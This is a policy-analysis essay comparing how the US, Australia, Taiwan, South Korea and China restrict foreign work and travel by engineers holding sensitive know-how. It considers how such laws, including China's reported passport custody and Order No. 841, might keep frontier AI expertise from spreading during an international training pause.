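In ordinary competition, delaying an engineer's move by a year works because AI know-how goes out of date quickly. By the time a DeepMind researcher can join a competitor, other laboratories may have discovered the same methods or moved on to better ones. A year can therefore be "forever in AI", and the employer loses little when the restriction ends.

An engineer's knowledge would go out of date more slowly during a pause. If the leading laboratories stopped their largest training runs, people in the participating states would produce little new know-how to replace what the engineer remembered. The engineer would forget details, and researchers elsewhere might rediscover some of them, but after a year of leave the engineer could still know more about frontier training than almost anyone in a non-participating state. By the time the restriction ended, that state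 would also have had a year to collect chips and prepare an offer.

Many restrictions could also end at about the same time. If companies sent their training teams home in the first week of a pause, a large group of British engineers would be free to work elsewhere after six months or a year, and Chinese engineers would follow within two years. A recruiter could wait for the date and hire a whole team. To prevent this, the employer would need the engineers to sign new agreements before the old ones expired, and each engineer could refuse.

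## Can a democracy stop its citizens from working for a foreign state?

A legislature can make it a crime to take a job with a foreign employer, even if the engineer never signed a noncompete clause or the former employer would not enforce one. The United States, Australia, Taiwan and South Korea restrict some work for foreign governments or companies, but none of them forbids it to citizens in general. Their laws apply to specific groups, usually former state employees or people who handle a listed technology. Most engineers at private AI laboratories belong to neither group.

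### Former American intelligence staff

In 2019 Reuters revealed that former NSA employees had worked in Abu Dhabi on Project Raven, which hacked the phones and computers of dissidents, journalists and rival governments for the United Arab Emirates. Two years later, three former members of US intelligence or the military who had done such work agreed to pay $1.685 million to avoid a trial. Prosecutors had charged them under arms-export and computer-hacking laws because taking the job was not itself a crime.

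In 2022, Congress restricted the work that some former intelligence employees may do for foreign governments. Section 3073a of title 50 of the U.S. Code applies to intelligence jobs that an agency head designates because they give access to exceptionally sensitive information. For 30 months after leaving such a job, a person may not work for any foreign government on national security, intelligence, military matters or internal security. The ban is permanent for the governments of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria. It also covers work for companies that a foreign government controls or largely finances. The maximum penalty for a violation includes five years in prison.

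An agency head can waive either restriction for up to five years at a time after finding that the job would not harm national security. The 30-month restriction pauses during a waiver, so nobody can wait it out while working abroad with permission.

The law also requires former staff to report any such foreign job when they accept it and at least once a year afterwards. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reporting Requirements for Former DOE-IN Employees* applies this duty even when they no longer need a waiver.

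No prosecution under section 3073a appears to be public. The Director of National Intelligence must tell Congress each year how many former employees hold foreign jobs of this kind, but can put details in a classified annex. The permanent ban is also too new to cover many people, since Congress applied it only to those who held a designated job after the agencies had updated their regulations.

### Australia's foreign work authorisations

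Australia's law also grew partly out of the case of a former US fighter pilot who moved to Australia, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets (SAMS)* (2026), a briefing for people who may need permission. The United States accuses the pilot of helping to train Chinese military pilots through an academy in South Africa.

The Parliament of Australia's *Defence Amendment (Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets) Act 2024* (2024) created two offences, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Section 115A requires former members of the armed forces and former civil servants in the defence department and the submarine agency to get a foreign work authorisation before they do any work, paid or unpaid, for a foreign military or government body. The minister has exempted Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The requirement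 still applies to work for every other country, including allies such as Japan and France.

The restriction lasts one, five or ten years, depending on the person's former job. The Australian Department of Defence says the period should be long enough for the person's sensitive knowledge to lose most of its value. That reasoning would be harder to apply during a training pause, because an idled engineer's knowledge would keep its value for longer.

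Applying costs nothing and takes about 60 days. The minister must refuse if the work would prejudice Australia's security, defence or international relations, but must first give the applicant at least 14 days to respond. Applicants can take a refusal to a tribunal. Naval Technology quotes Peter West, the defence department's chief security officer, as expecting that "in most cases there will be no issues". West also said that an Australian working for Boeing would still need permission if the Indian government had hired Boeing to train its pilots, because the training would benefit India.

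Section 115B applies to all other Australian citizens and permanent residents, including those who have never worked for the state. Without an authorisation, they may not train a foreign military or government body in military tactics, or in the military goods, software and technology on the first part of Australia's export-control list. Informal and unpaid training counts. In one of the department's practice scenarios, a French university invites a professor of encryption to lecture on hostile military encryption techniques and provide training. She has never served in defence or held a clearance, and the material is unclassified, but she may still need an authorisation.

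*SA Army reservist charged with breaching Defence legislation* (2026), an Australian Federal Police statement from April, reports the first prosecution under section 115A, of a 25-year-old man who allegedly served as a drone operator in Ukraine's armed forces. He had been back in Australia since January, and a court granted him bail, according to SBS. Australia supports Ukraine in the war, so the charge shows how widely a law can reach when it covers nearly every foreign government. Such a case can also be simple, since prosecutors need to prove that he did the work but not that he revealed any secrets.

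A July consultation paper, the Australian Department of Defence's *Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets* (2026), has since proposed extending the restrictions from one year to five for air traffic controllers, air base guards and air force police, and from five years to ten for some business analysts. It is not obvious that these people have the most dangerous knowledge. For three of the four jobs, the department's reason is consistency with similar jobs.

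### American engineers in Chinese chip plants

In October 2022 the United States restricted the work of private citizens who had never had access to government secrets. BIS announced that a "US person" would need a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China. The rule is now in section 744.6 of the EAR, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (Code of Federal Regulations, as of August 2026).

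A "US person" is any American citizen, permanent resident or protected person, such as a refugee, anywhere in the world, or anyone physically in the United States. This definition nearly reverses the deemed-export rule. If the three hypothetical engineers from China all moved to a chip plant in Shanghai, section 744.6 would still restrict the naturalized citizen, and the permanent resident while she kept that status, but it would no longer restrict the H-1B worker.

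The rule restricts particular tasks. A US person needs a licence from BIS to authorize or carry out the delivery of equipment, software or technology to a plant that makes advanced chips, or to service equipment there, if the plant's owner has its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS usually refuses to grant one. Office work such as arranging shipments is allowed, as is anything involving only published information. The restriction has no end date, and deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

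The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 publicly traded Chinese chip companies, many of whom now had to choose between their job and their citizenship. Companies reacted within days. The chip-equipment maker Naura reportedly told its American engineers to stop development work, and the memory maker YMTC reportedly asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave. The Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. BIS later exempted people who work for companies based in the United States or in listed partner countries, including the Netherlands, so the rule now mainly restricts Americans who work for Chinese companies.

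No reliable count exists of how many engineers left, and no prosecution of an individual under the chip provisions appears to have become public. Employers seem to have done most of the enforcement, because they needed American equipment and did not want to provoke the US government further. A foreign laboratory that already had the chips it needed would have less reason to cooperate.

Some people gave up their American citizenship and stayed in their jobs. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, was an American citizen when the rule came out, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese. A former citizen who lives outside the United States is no longer a US person. For someone born in China who already lives there, changing citizenship may be easier than changing careers. Changing citizenship would be much harder for an American with no other nationality.

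The departures did not stop China from making advanced chips. In September 2023 analysts found a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, in a new Huawei phone. SMIC had bought much of its equipment before the controls, and most of its engineers were not American, so the chip is weak evidence of how much the lost staff had mattered. But it does show that SMIC had enough skilled people to continue without them.

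### Taiwan's travel approvals

Taiwan restricts some people's travel to mainland China. Under Article 9 of its Cross-Strait Act, they need a committee's permission before each visit. The committee includes the interior ministry, the National Security Bureau and the Mainland Affairs Council. The rule has long covered officials who handle secrets. Since 28 April 2023 it has also covered people who work on "national core key technologies" with government money, including employees of private companies. It applies to them during the work and for three years afterwards, and they must also report to the employer or funding agency when they return from a visit.

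Under Taiwan's rules, a project qualifies if it is expected to produce a listed technology and the government pays more than half of the cost. The organisation doing the research names the project leader and everyone else who could learn technical secrets. The funding agency passes those names to the immigration agency and tells the people named. Border officers therefore have a list of individuals to check, which neither the American chip rule nor the Australian law provides.

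The government's proposed amendment set the fine for an unapproved trip at NT$2 million to NT$10 million, or about US$72,000 to US$358,000 at the time, according to the Taipei Times (2021). The legislature passed the amendment in 2022. The fine would ruin many civil servants, but a company that wanted a leading AI engineer badly enough could pay it. Little is public about how often the committee refuses permission or how many people have paid fines.

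The Taipei Times (2021) also reported an early complaint from the Economic Democracy Union, a civic group, that the rule covered too few people to curb the theft of trade secrets. The funding condition supports this criticism, because a chip designer whose employer pays for its own research can know as much as a colleague on a subsidised project and still travel freely.

Taiwan has instead kept adding technologies to its list. The first list, of December 2023, had 22 items. The Taipei Times (2024) reported a plan to add ten more, including the design of AI chips. The list now has 42, and in November 2026 the National Science and Technology Council proposed 46. Digitimes (2026) mentions satellites among the additions, and the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN says the revision covers fields including semiconductors and AI. The council expects to settle the list by the end of the year. The Taipei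 Times (2025) reported that the cabinet also wants more public servants to need approval. The cabinet's December 2025 bill would extend the requirement to legislators and to lower-ranking civil servants who do no classified work.

Taiwan also protects the technology itself. Article 3 of its National Security Act forbids anyone to steal, disclose or misuse trade secrets in core technologies for the benefit of a foreign country, China or an organisation that either controls. Chung's *Economic spies may face up to 12 years in prison* reports a maximum sentence of 12 years. In August 2025 prosecutors used the Act against three engineers accused of taking secrets of the chipmaker TSMC's 2-nanometre process. The secrets were allegedly destined for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment supplier, so the travel rule, which covers only trips to mainland China, would not have applied.

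Taiwan also acts against recruiters. Chinese companies may not do business there from unapproved offices, and anyone who lends such a company a name to operate under can go to prison for up to three years, according to the Liberty Times. These rules restrict the employer's agents and leave the engineer free to travel, but they can work only when the recruiting happens in Taiwan.

### South Korea's designated specialists

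South Korea has relied on criminal law to protect technology and on contracts to restrict people. Its Industrial Technology Protection Act lets the industry ministry designate national core technologies, mainly in manufacturing fields such as chips, displays, batteries and shipbuilding. A company needs the ministry's approval to export a core technology it developed with state funds, and must notify the ministry before exporting any other core technology. Illegally taking a core technology abroad carries at least three years in prison. Since July 2025 the fine can reach 6.5 billion won, roughly $4.5 million.

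A second law, in force since August 2022, covers specialists in a narrower set of strategic technologies. An employer can ask the ministry to designate specialists. The employer can then sign contracts with them that forbid a move to a foreign competitor for an agreed time and require them to report new jobs. It can also ask the ministry for records of their trips abroad. The state identifies the specialists and supplies information, but the employer has to persuade them to sign and go to court to enforce the contracts.

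Courts have enforced contracts of this kind even when the new employer is from an allied country. A memory chip researcher left SK Hynix in July 2022 with a two-year noncompete and joined Micron, an American competitor. In February 2024, with only about five months of the noncompete left, a Seoul court ordered the researcher to stop working at Micron and set a penalty of 10 million won, about $7,500, for each day the researcher did not comply.

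Criminal cases have brought much heavier penalties. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer. His sentence was far longer than the one Linwei Ding received in California, but in both cases prosecutors acted after the technology had been taken.

### Following the person or the information

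A law can restrict what people may do because of a past job, their nationality or their inclusion on a list. It can instead protect particular information, in which case it applies to anyone who holds that information, and they break it only by using or revealing the information without permission.

| Law | What it follows | Does it bind people who never worked for the state? | Does it reach a citizen already abroad? |
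|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rule | The person, for listed tasks | Yes | Yes, until they give up citizenship |
| US rule for former intelligence staff | The person | Only contractors | Yes |
| Australia, foreign work | The person, for one to ten years | No | Yes |
| Australia, military training | The subject taught | Yes, citizens and permanent residents | Yes |
| Taiwan, travel approval | The person, until three years after the work ends | Yes, if the state pays for most of the project | On paper, if they enter mainland China |
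| Taiwan, trade secrets | The information | Yes | Yes, including use of the secrets abroad |
| South Korea, specialist contracts | The person | Yes, if they sign | Only if a court order has some hold on them |
| South Korea, core technologies | The information | Yes | Yes |

Laws that restrict the sharing of secret information, rather than employment, are fairer to the individual because an engineer can take any job and use ordinary skills without committing a crime. But prosecutors must identify the secret, show that it was not already public and prove that the engineer passed it on, usually with evidence from another country.

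It is much easier to prove that someone took a job than that they revealed information. A pay record or a photograph in a foreign uniform may be enough. Investigators in Adelaide said they had found images on the reservist's devices that linked him to a foreign conflict. But a law against taking the job also stops people who would have revealed nothing. Australia and the American intelligence agencies soften this by granting permission case by case, which gives officials wide discretion over people's careers.

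The American chip rule is the most useful model for controlling know-how because it restricts specific tasks. Citizens who service a machine at a restricted plant break the rule whether they learned the skill from a secret manual, a university course or twenty years of practice. A similar rule for AI would forbid work on training runs above an agreed size. Export law may not cover knowledge such as the fact that a certain method fails at scale, but under this rule prosecutors would not need to show where an engineer had learned it.

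### Citizens who have already left

As written, most of these laws apply abroad. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR* applies the controls to US persons "wherever located". Australia's offences apply to citizens and residents even when they act entirely in another country. The American intelligence rule doesn't mention location, but a ban on working for foreign governments would make little sense if it applied only inside the United States.

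A government can enforce such a ban by arresting the person on a visit home or asking a friendly country to extradite him. Officers charged the Australian reservist after he had come back. The Australian Department of Veterans' Affairs' *Thinking about working overseas?* mentions that the United States has also recently charged former military personnel over unauthorised training of foreign forces. Someone who settles permanently in a non-participating state that refuses extradition can avoid arrest, though he might have to give up visiting his parents and travelling through most of the participating states. That could deter an engineer who would leave family behind far more than an immigrant who is returning to his family.

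Of the five systems, only Taiwan's gives border officials a list of names before anyone breaks the law. It works best on people who fly directly to China. An engineer can fly to Tokyo without approval and continue to China from there. The second flight still breaks the law, but Taiwanese officers could no longer prevent it.

### Extending the laws to AI engineers

The American rule on US persons comes closest to covering private AI engineers, and part of it already covers them. Section 744.6 forbids any US person to take a job that they know may assist military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. The ban applies whether the job involves chips, languages or training a model. BIS can also notify a named individual that a particular activity needs a licence, either in writing or orally with written confirmation within two working days.

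In May 2025, on the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued a policy statement explaining what this means for AI. It warned US persons that they may need a licence for any employment or service that helps to train an AI model for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, if they know that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An American could therefore still join a Chinese laboratory to work on a commercial chatbot, unless a more specific restriction applied, but would take a legal risk if the laboratory also had contracts with military intelligence.

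In July 2024, BIS proposed extending the restrictions on US persons to cover work for the ordinary armed forces and for intelligence and security services of certain countries. The regulation in force in August 2026 still named only military intelligence.

Congress would probably have to act before BIS could forbid civilian frontier training. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate Americans' activities connected to a short list of dangers, such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS used this power to restrict work on advanced chips by reasoning that such work could support weapons of mass destruction. It could try the same argument for very large training runs, but the argument would be weaker for a laboratory in a friendly country with no weapons programme, and a pause would have to cover such laboratories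 too. Congress could remove the doubt by adding training above a set threshold to the list.

In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that went much further. The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have barred Americans from conducting AI research and development in China or with many Chinese organisations. The bill went to committee. Its aim was to help the United States compete with China, so it would have blocked cooperation with a country that would need to join a pause, while leaving Americans free to train models almost anywhere else.

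The intelligence rule could cover some AI engineers without a new law, because it counts contractors of an intelligence agency as employees. If the NSA contracted the few cryptography researchers it wants to work with, its director could designate their positions as sensitive, and the 30-month and permanent bans would then apply. The same could happen to idled engineers who took government work on verifying a pause. But the rule restricts only later jobs related to security, intelligence or the military, and only for a foreign government or a company that such a government controls or largely finances. It would often not cover work at a privately funded laboratory training a general-purpose model.

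Australia came close to considering a wider group. In March 2024 the parliamentary intelligence committee recommended letting the minister define classes of people who were not former defence personnel, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Intelligence Committee tables report on military secrets legislation* (2024). The Act as passed lets the minister exempt groups of former staff from section 115A, but not add anyone. Parliament would have to amend it to cover a private laboratory's engineers and to extend it beyond work for governments and the companies they control. The ban on military training could apply to such engineers only if they taught a listed subject.

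In other respects the Australian law would adapt well to a pause. Every country is restricted unless the minister exempts it, so a government could exempt the participating states and end the exemption for any that withdrew. The minister must already refuse work that would harm international relations, which might include helping a foreign government undermine an agreement Australia had signed. The graded periods would also let officials vary the restriction by job, with perhaps five years for someone who ran large training experiments and none for someone in sales.

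Taiwan and South Korea could restrict some AI engineers without a new statute by adding frontier training methods to their lists of protected technologies. In Taiwan, this would still miss engineers whose employers had received no government money. The government could lower the 50 percent funding threshold by regulation, but the Act requires some public funding and restricts travel only to China. The legislature would have to vote to cover every AI engineer and every non-participating state. South Korea's contracts already cover moves to competitors anywhere abroad, but an engineer who has just lost a job because of a pause has little reason to sign one unless the company or the state pays.

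Timing would matter in all four places. Australia applied section 115A to people who had left the defence department years before, if they did the foreign work after the law took effect. A law on frontier training could also bind engineers who were already idle. Australia allowed three months before the offences applied, which gave people time to seek permission. An engineer with an offer from a non-participating state could use the same three months to leave, and the government could then no longer arrest them for breaking the new law.

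## How does China limit foreign travel by its AI specialists?

China can stop an AI engineer from leaving the country even if the engineer has not taken a foreign job or revealed any information. Most of the American, Australian and South Korean laws punish people after they have done one of these things, and Taiwan requires advance permission only for visits to mainland China.

Chinese officials advise some executives not to travel, and some companies hold their employees' passports. Government agencies also reportedly require certain AI specialists to get permission before each trip abroad. The evidence for these practices comes almost entirely from news reports with unnamed sources. In addition, a published regulation, Order No. 841 of the State Council (China's cabinet), lets ministries bar a citizen from leaving the country after a breach of technology-trade rules.

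Most Chinese people can travel abroad fairly freely. China has long limited private trips by senior officials and by executives of state companies who see confidential information, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect* (2026). By 2023 it had tightened the limits on ordinary civil servants and staff of state-linked companies. More recently, it has extended them to AI engineers at private companies.

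### Advice and surrendered passports

In March 2025, Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* cites concerns about data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff. The Wall Street Journal's account, summarized in The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, adds a fear that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Chinese officials may have had in mind the case of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief. Canadian police arrested her at Washington's request in December 2018, and she did not return home until September 2021.

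The advice concerned only one country, so an executive could follow it and still fly to Singapore or Abu Dhabi. It carried no published penalty, but a founder who needs government licences, state customers and permission to list shares would be unwise to ignore it.

DeepSeek's staff began handing in their passports shortly after the company released its R1 model, according to The Next Web. The article dates this to March 2026, but R1 came out in January 2025, so it probably happened in spring 2025. By May 2026, other private companies were reportedly asking senior researchers to do the same. The formal reason was that their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets.

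Private companies can stop employees from travelling abroad by taking their passports, but the legal basis for this is doubtful. China's Passport Law forbids anyone to withhold a passport unlawfully, so an employer seems to need either the employee's consent or an official instruction. According to The Next Web, companies sometimes describe the practice as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance.

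Whether the company or officials made the rule could matter to an engineer who resigns. The company should return the passport when the job ends if the rule was its own, but if officials made the rule, they may want the company to keep the passport or may impose their own restriction. No public account describes what happened when a DeepSeek employee left and asked for a passport back.

### The forced unwinding of the Manus sale

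Manus is a start-up that makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Its founders built the company in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy the company for about $2 billion.

Chinese authorities then reviewed the sale. In March 2026 they reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese body that advises companies on trade controls. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that they also blocked the co-founders. In April, Beijing told Meta to unwind the purchase. By late September Meta had begun to separate the two companies' operations and data systems, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026).

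Moving the headquarters to Singapore did not protect the founders from an exit ban, because China can impose one on anyone physically in the country. The ban may also have given officials more influence over the sale than they would have had through control over a Singaporean company's shares alone. Neither CISTEC nor Nusca identifies the legal basis for holding the founders. Order No. 841 did not exist yet, but an older law allowed exit bans on national-security grounds.

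China began limiting travel by AI specialists before Meta bought Manus, since DeepSeek's staff appear to have surrendered their passports about nine months earlier. Many accounts still treat the Manus sale as the reason for the wider limits. The sale probably did make officials more worried, and the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg report, writes that it increased their fear of losing technology and talent. Newtalk, working from the same report, adds that no evidence shows the sale directly caused the later limits on specialists and their families.

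The Next Web reports that in late April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and other agencies also told leading AI companies, including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, to refuse American investment unless they had clearance. Several start-ups began to consider moving their legal home from overseas back to mainland China. If they do, fewer founders will have a foreign headquarters to move to.

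### Approval before each trip

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun to restrict foreign travel by leading AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), the restrictions cover people who do advanced AI work and whom the agencies consider strategically important. They need approval from the "relevant authorities" before they go abroad. The reporting relies on anonymous sources familiar with the matter.

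Nusca says the group includes founders, researchers and executives, but it is unclear whether agencies choose people by seniority or by their work. The Next Web's version of the same report emphasizes that researchers surrender their passports to their employers. Both accounts could be right, because a company could keep the passports and return one when travel is approved.

According to a Bloomberg report on 28 September, agencies had told some founders and heads of strategically important companies that their families now also needed permission to travel abroad. The rule covers the spouses and children of certain executives in AI and chipmaking, even for short trips. Newtalk stresses that this is not a complete travel ban, and that nobody outside the government knows whether it applies to the families of all restricted specialists. Officials reportedly plan to add more people over time.

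Including families makes the approval system considerably stronger. An executive whose family stays in China during a conference trip has a good reason to come back, so officials can allow useful business travel with less risk. The system also burdens relatives who may know nothing about AI.

Newspapers in many countries have repeated the two Bloomberg reports, but most of their stories add no independent source. The reports are still plausible because they are consistent with each other, name particular companies, and fit what happened at DeepSeek and Manus. They are weaker evidence of how the system works day to day, since the published accounts name no engineer who applied for a trip and was refused.

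DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented publicly by the evening of the May report, according to The Next Web. The government does not appear to have published a list of restricted people, the criteria for choosing them or a procedure for applying. The Next Web suggests that several thousand researchers could eventually be affected, but gives no source. DeepSeek's main papers name only a few hundred researchers, so restrictions on several thousand would cover the senior technical staff of many companies.

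It is also unclear how long approval takes, how often agencies refuse it, and whether specialists still need it after leaving their jobs. The last question would matter most during a training pause. If the requirement ended with the job and a company dismissed its training team, the people the agencies had meant to keep in China could leave without approval.

### What Order No. 841 allows

The State Council issued Order No. 841 in July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. Most of its 19 articles cover safety warnings for tourists, false visa applications and the agencies that help people with travel documents, and have little to do with technology. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), the official announcement in English, does not mention technology.

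Article 4, the important part for AI staff, lists three grounds for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving China (State Council, 2026).

| Ground for an exit ban | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The person has served administrative detention, which police can impose without a trial, for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
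| The person has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the person's provincial government after an embassy or similar body has checked the facts | Six months to three years after the person returns to China |
| The person has broken export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry and other State Council departments | No limit stated |

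*China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026), a guide for multinational companies, notes that only bans on the technology ground have no fixed time limit. Such a ban could last a few weeks or many years, and Article 4 does not require the ministry to review it after any particular period.

What appears to be the government's explanatory question-and-answer text, in a machine translation published by Zhitongcaijing (2026), refers to people who leave the country and then illegally transfer technology overseas. The ban is meant to prevent such cases, but it requires an earlier violation. It is therefore better suited to stopping someone whom investigators have already caught emailing controlled designs, and who might take more on the next trip, than an engineer with a clean record.

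Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write that under this clause officials may not bar someone from leaving merely because of their job or employer, and that Order No. 841 creates no general system of exit approval. If they are right, the order cannot be the legal basis for the approvals Bloomberg describes, which depend on a person's importance rather than on any offence.

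CISTEC reads Article 4 more broadly, as a clear basis for an exit ban whenever someone might threaten national security, even if they have not broken a specific law such as an export-control statute. The wording supports Song and Guan on the main point, because the technology ground requires a violation. But the text adds "or other regulations", so the violation need not concern trade. It also need not be a crime, and the person need only have created a possible danger. A ministry that wanted to impose a ban could probably find a suitable breach in many cases.

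The broader power that CISTEC describes already exists in the parent statute, in force since July 2013. Article 12 of the NPC's *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (English text dated 2018) lets State Council departments bar citizens from leaving China if they may endanger national security and interests, even without a violation. Order No. 841 mainly states explicitly that this power can be used in technology cases and gives the commerce ministry a named role.

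According to The Express Tribune, Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, told reporters that the new rules "legalise" border practices that had no legal foundation. That overstates the case for formal exit bans, which already had a legal basis in the 2013 law. The claim is more accurate for private employers' practice of holding passports, but the new rules do not legalize that practice. Song and Guan distinguish an employer's custody of documents and its internal approvals from a formal ban, which border officers enforce only after a competent authority has notified them.

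Shen was especially worried about Taiwanese people who work in technology. Beijing, which regards them as Chinese citizens, replied that the rules give them better legal protection. Article 4 does not cover foreign engineers at Chinese companies, but the parent law lets officials stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects or defendants in a criminal case or if another law or regulation bars their departure.

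### Questions at the border

Article 3 of the order could affect even an engineer who has broken no technology rule. It requires travellers to give true and lawful reasons when they apply to leave. Immigration officers may ask about those reasons, require documents or electronic data as proof, and refuse exit to anyone who makes a false statement.

An engineer with a job offer from a foreign laboratory might tell the officer that the trip is a holiday. If the officer finds the offer in the engineer's email, the officer can refuse the trip for the lie alone. Telling the truth would be safer under Article 3, but it could alert an agency with other powers.

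The order caused alarm. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a reposted Globe and Mail story, reports that Beijing resident Miles Zheng felt no panic until social media filled with warnings about 15 September. The Cyberspace Administration of China replied that the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The same article quotes the consultancy Trivium, which saw the regulation as a further sign of how serious China is about keeping "key tech and technical knowledge" at home.

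Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, thinks the power is broad because officials can define security vaguely and change the definition. He said that outsiders will learn how China uses it only "after there are cases of implementation", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). No ban on technology grounds appears to have become public since September. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the authorities don't have to announce a ban and sometimes don't even have to tell the person concerned.

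### Notice and appeal

Article 6 normally entitles a barred person to a written notice. The department that made the decision must state the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge it. This is better than learning of the ban at the airport without explanation, but the article does not require the notice to arrive before the person tries to leave.

The department may withhold the notice if giving it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or a similar matter. Technology cases will often involve national security, so the exception could cover many of the engineers who most need the protection. Border officers tell the traveller only what the department has authorized them to say.

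Order No. 841 creates no special appeal court, but China's general administrative law lets a person ask a ministry to reconsider its own decision, and then sue or ask the State Council for a final ruling. Neither the State Council nor a court is likely to overrule a ministry readily on technological security. Someone who was given no reasons would also struggle to explain why the decision was wrong.

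Zhou mentions no implementing rules that define industrial or technological security or specify how a ministry should set the length of a ban. Until such rules or decided cases appear, a Chinese engineer can't easily predict which breaches would lead to a short ban, a long one or none.

An engineer subject to the reported approval system has no published decision to challenge, and The Next Web describes the surrender of passports as an informal exit ban without judicial review. International law protects a right to leave one's country, though states may limit it.

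### People who hold state secrets

China's clearest published rules on exit approval apply to people who handle state secrets. Under the State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, they need permission to go abroad. The authorities must refuse permission if the trip would endanger national security or cause major harm to national interests.

The restriction continues after the job ends. During what Chinese law calls a declassification period, a former secret-holder may travel abroad or take a new job only as the rules allow. The period commonly lasts one to five years, depending on how sensitive the work was.

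Chinese law also defines secrets more broadly. It lists science and technology among the subjects that can be state secrets and, unlike the American executive order, does not limit them to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Chinese officials could therefore go further than American officials in treating a private laboratory's training methods as secret. The State Council's rules (2014, revised in 2024) make organizations responsible for their own secrecy work and give their heads overall responsibility, so a company with secret work has its own reason to watch its staff closely.

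This system may be the legal basis for some of the reported approvals, since the stated reason for collecting passports is that researchers might see state secrets. But no public document shows that Alibaba's or DeepSeek's engineers are formally classified as secret-holders. The law also applies only to people in designated posts, so a company that collects passports because its researchers might see a secret later is going beyond it.

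Formal designation would be much more useful for a pause than informal custody, because it would bind an engineer for a known period after the training stopped. That would answer the question the Bloomberg reports leave open. But the engineer would have to be designated while still in the job.

### Staff sent abroad as a transfer of technology

Manus showed Beijing that a company can take technology out of China by moving its people. A regulation on outbound investment that directly addresses this took effect on 1 July 2026. Premier Li Qiang signed it as Order No. 837 on 5 May, according to Xinhua's *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026).

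Article 13 forbids investors to transfer prohibited technology, or to transfer restricted technology without permission. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), also at Han Kun, explain that this covers transfers through people, including sending technicians abroad, organizing staff to work in another country, giving cross-border technical guidance and arranging training abroad. Xie and colleagues see this as evidence that regulators understand the disguised exports common in foreign investments.

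A Chinese company that wanted to open a laboratory in a non-participating state therefore could not avoid export law by sending engineers without any files. The rule comes closer to controlling know-how than the American deemed-export rule.

The regulation applies only to investors, including individuals resident in mainland China as well as companies. An engineer who starts a company abroad is probably an investor, but one who resigns and takes a salaried job with a foreign laboratory has not made an investment. Export-control law may still apply to what that engineer reveals.

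The regulation also covers deals that take place entirely outside China. Morrison Foerster explains that Chinese authorities may review a foreign transaction or reorganization that could affect national security, wherever the companies are registered. The firm expects this to make "offshore washing" harder. In offshore washing, a Chinese technology company moves its people, assets and legal home abroad to raise foreign money or prepare a sale. The regulation came too late to apply to Manus, but it would cover similar cases in the future.

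The regulation allows fines of up to 10 percent of the investment, and of up to 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) for the executives responsible. The authorities can also ban the investor from further foreign investment for one to three years. A founder who stood to gain millions from a sale could easily pay $14,000, so the risk of being barred from leaving China would be a much stronger deterrent. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) concludes that the two regulations together give China an explicit legal basis for limiting travel in technology-export cases.

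### The draft list of 23 AI technologies

Exit bans under Article 4 of Order No. 841 can rest on a breach of export law, which must involve something that law controls. The commerce ministry can therefore widen the ground for these bans by adding technologies to a control list, without amending the order.

China has restricted exports of some AI technology since August 2020, when it added items such as speech synthesis and personalized recommendation to its export control catalogue. The US government was then demanding the sale of TikTok, which relies on a recommendation algorithm.

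On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

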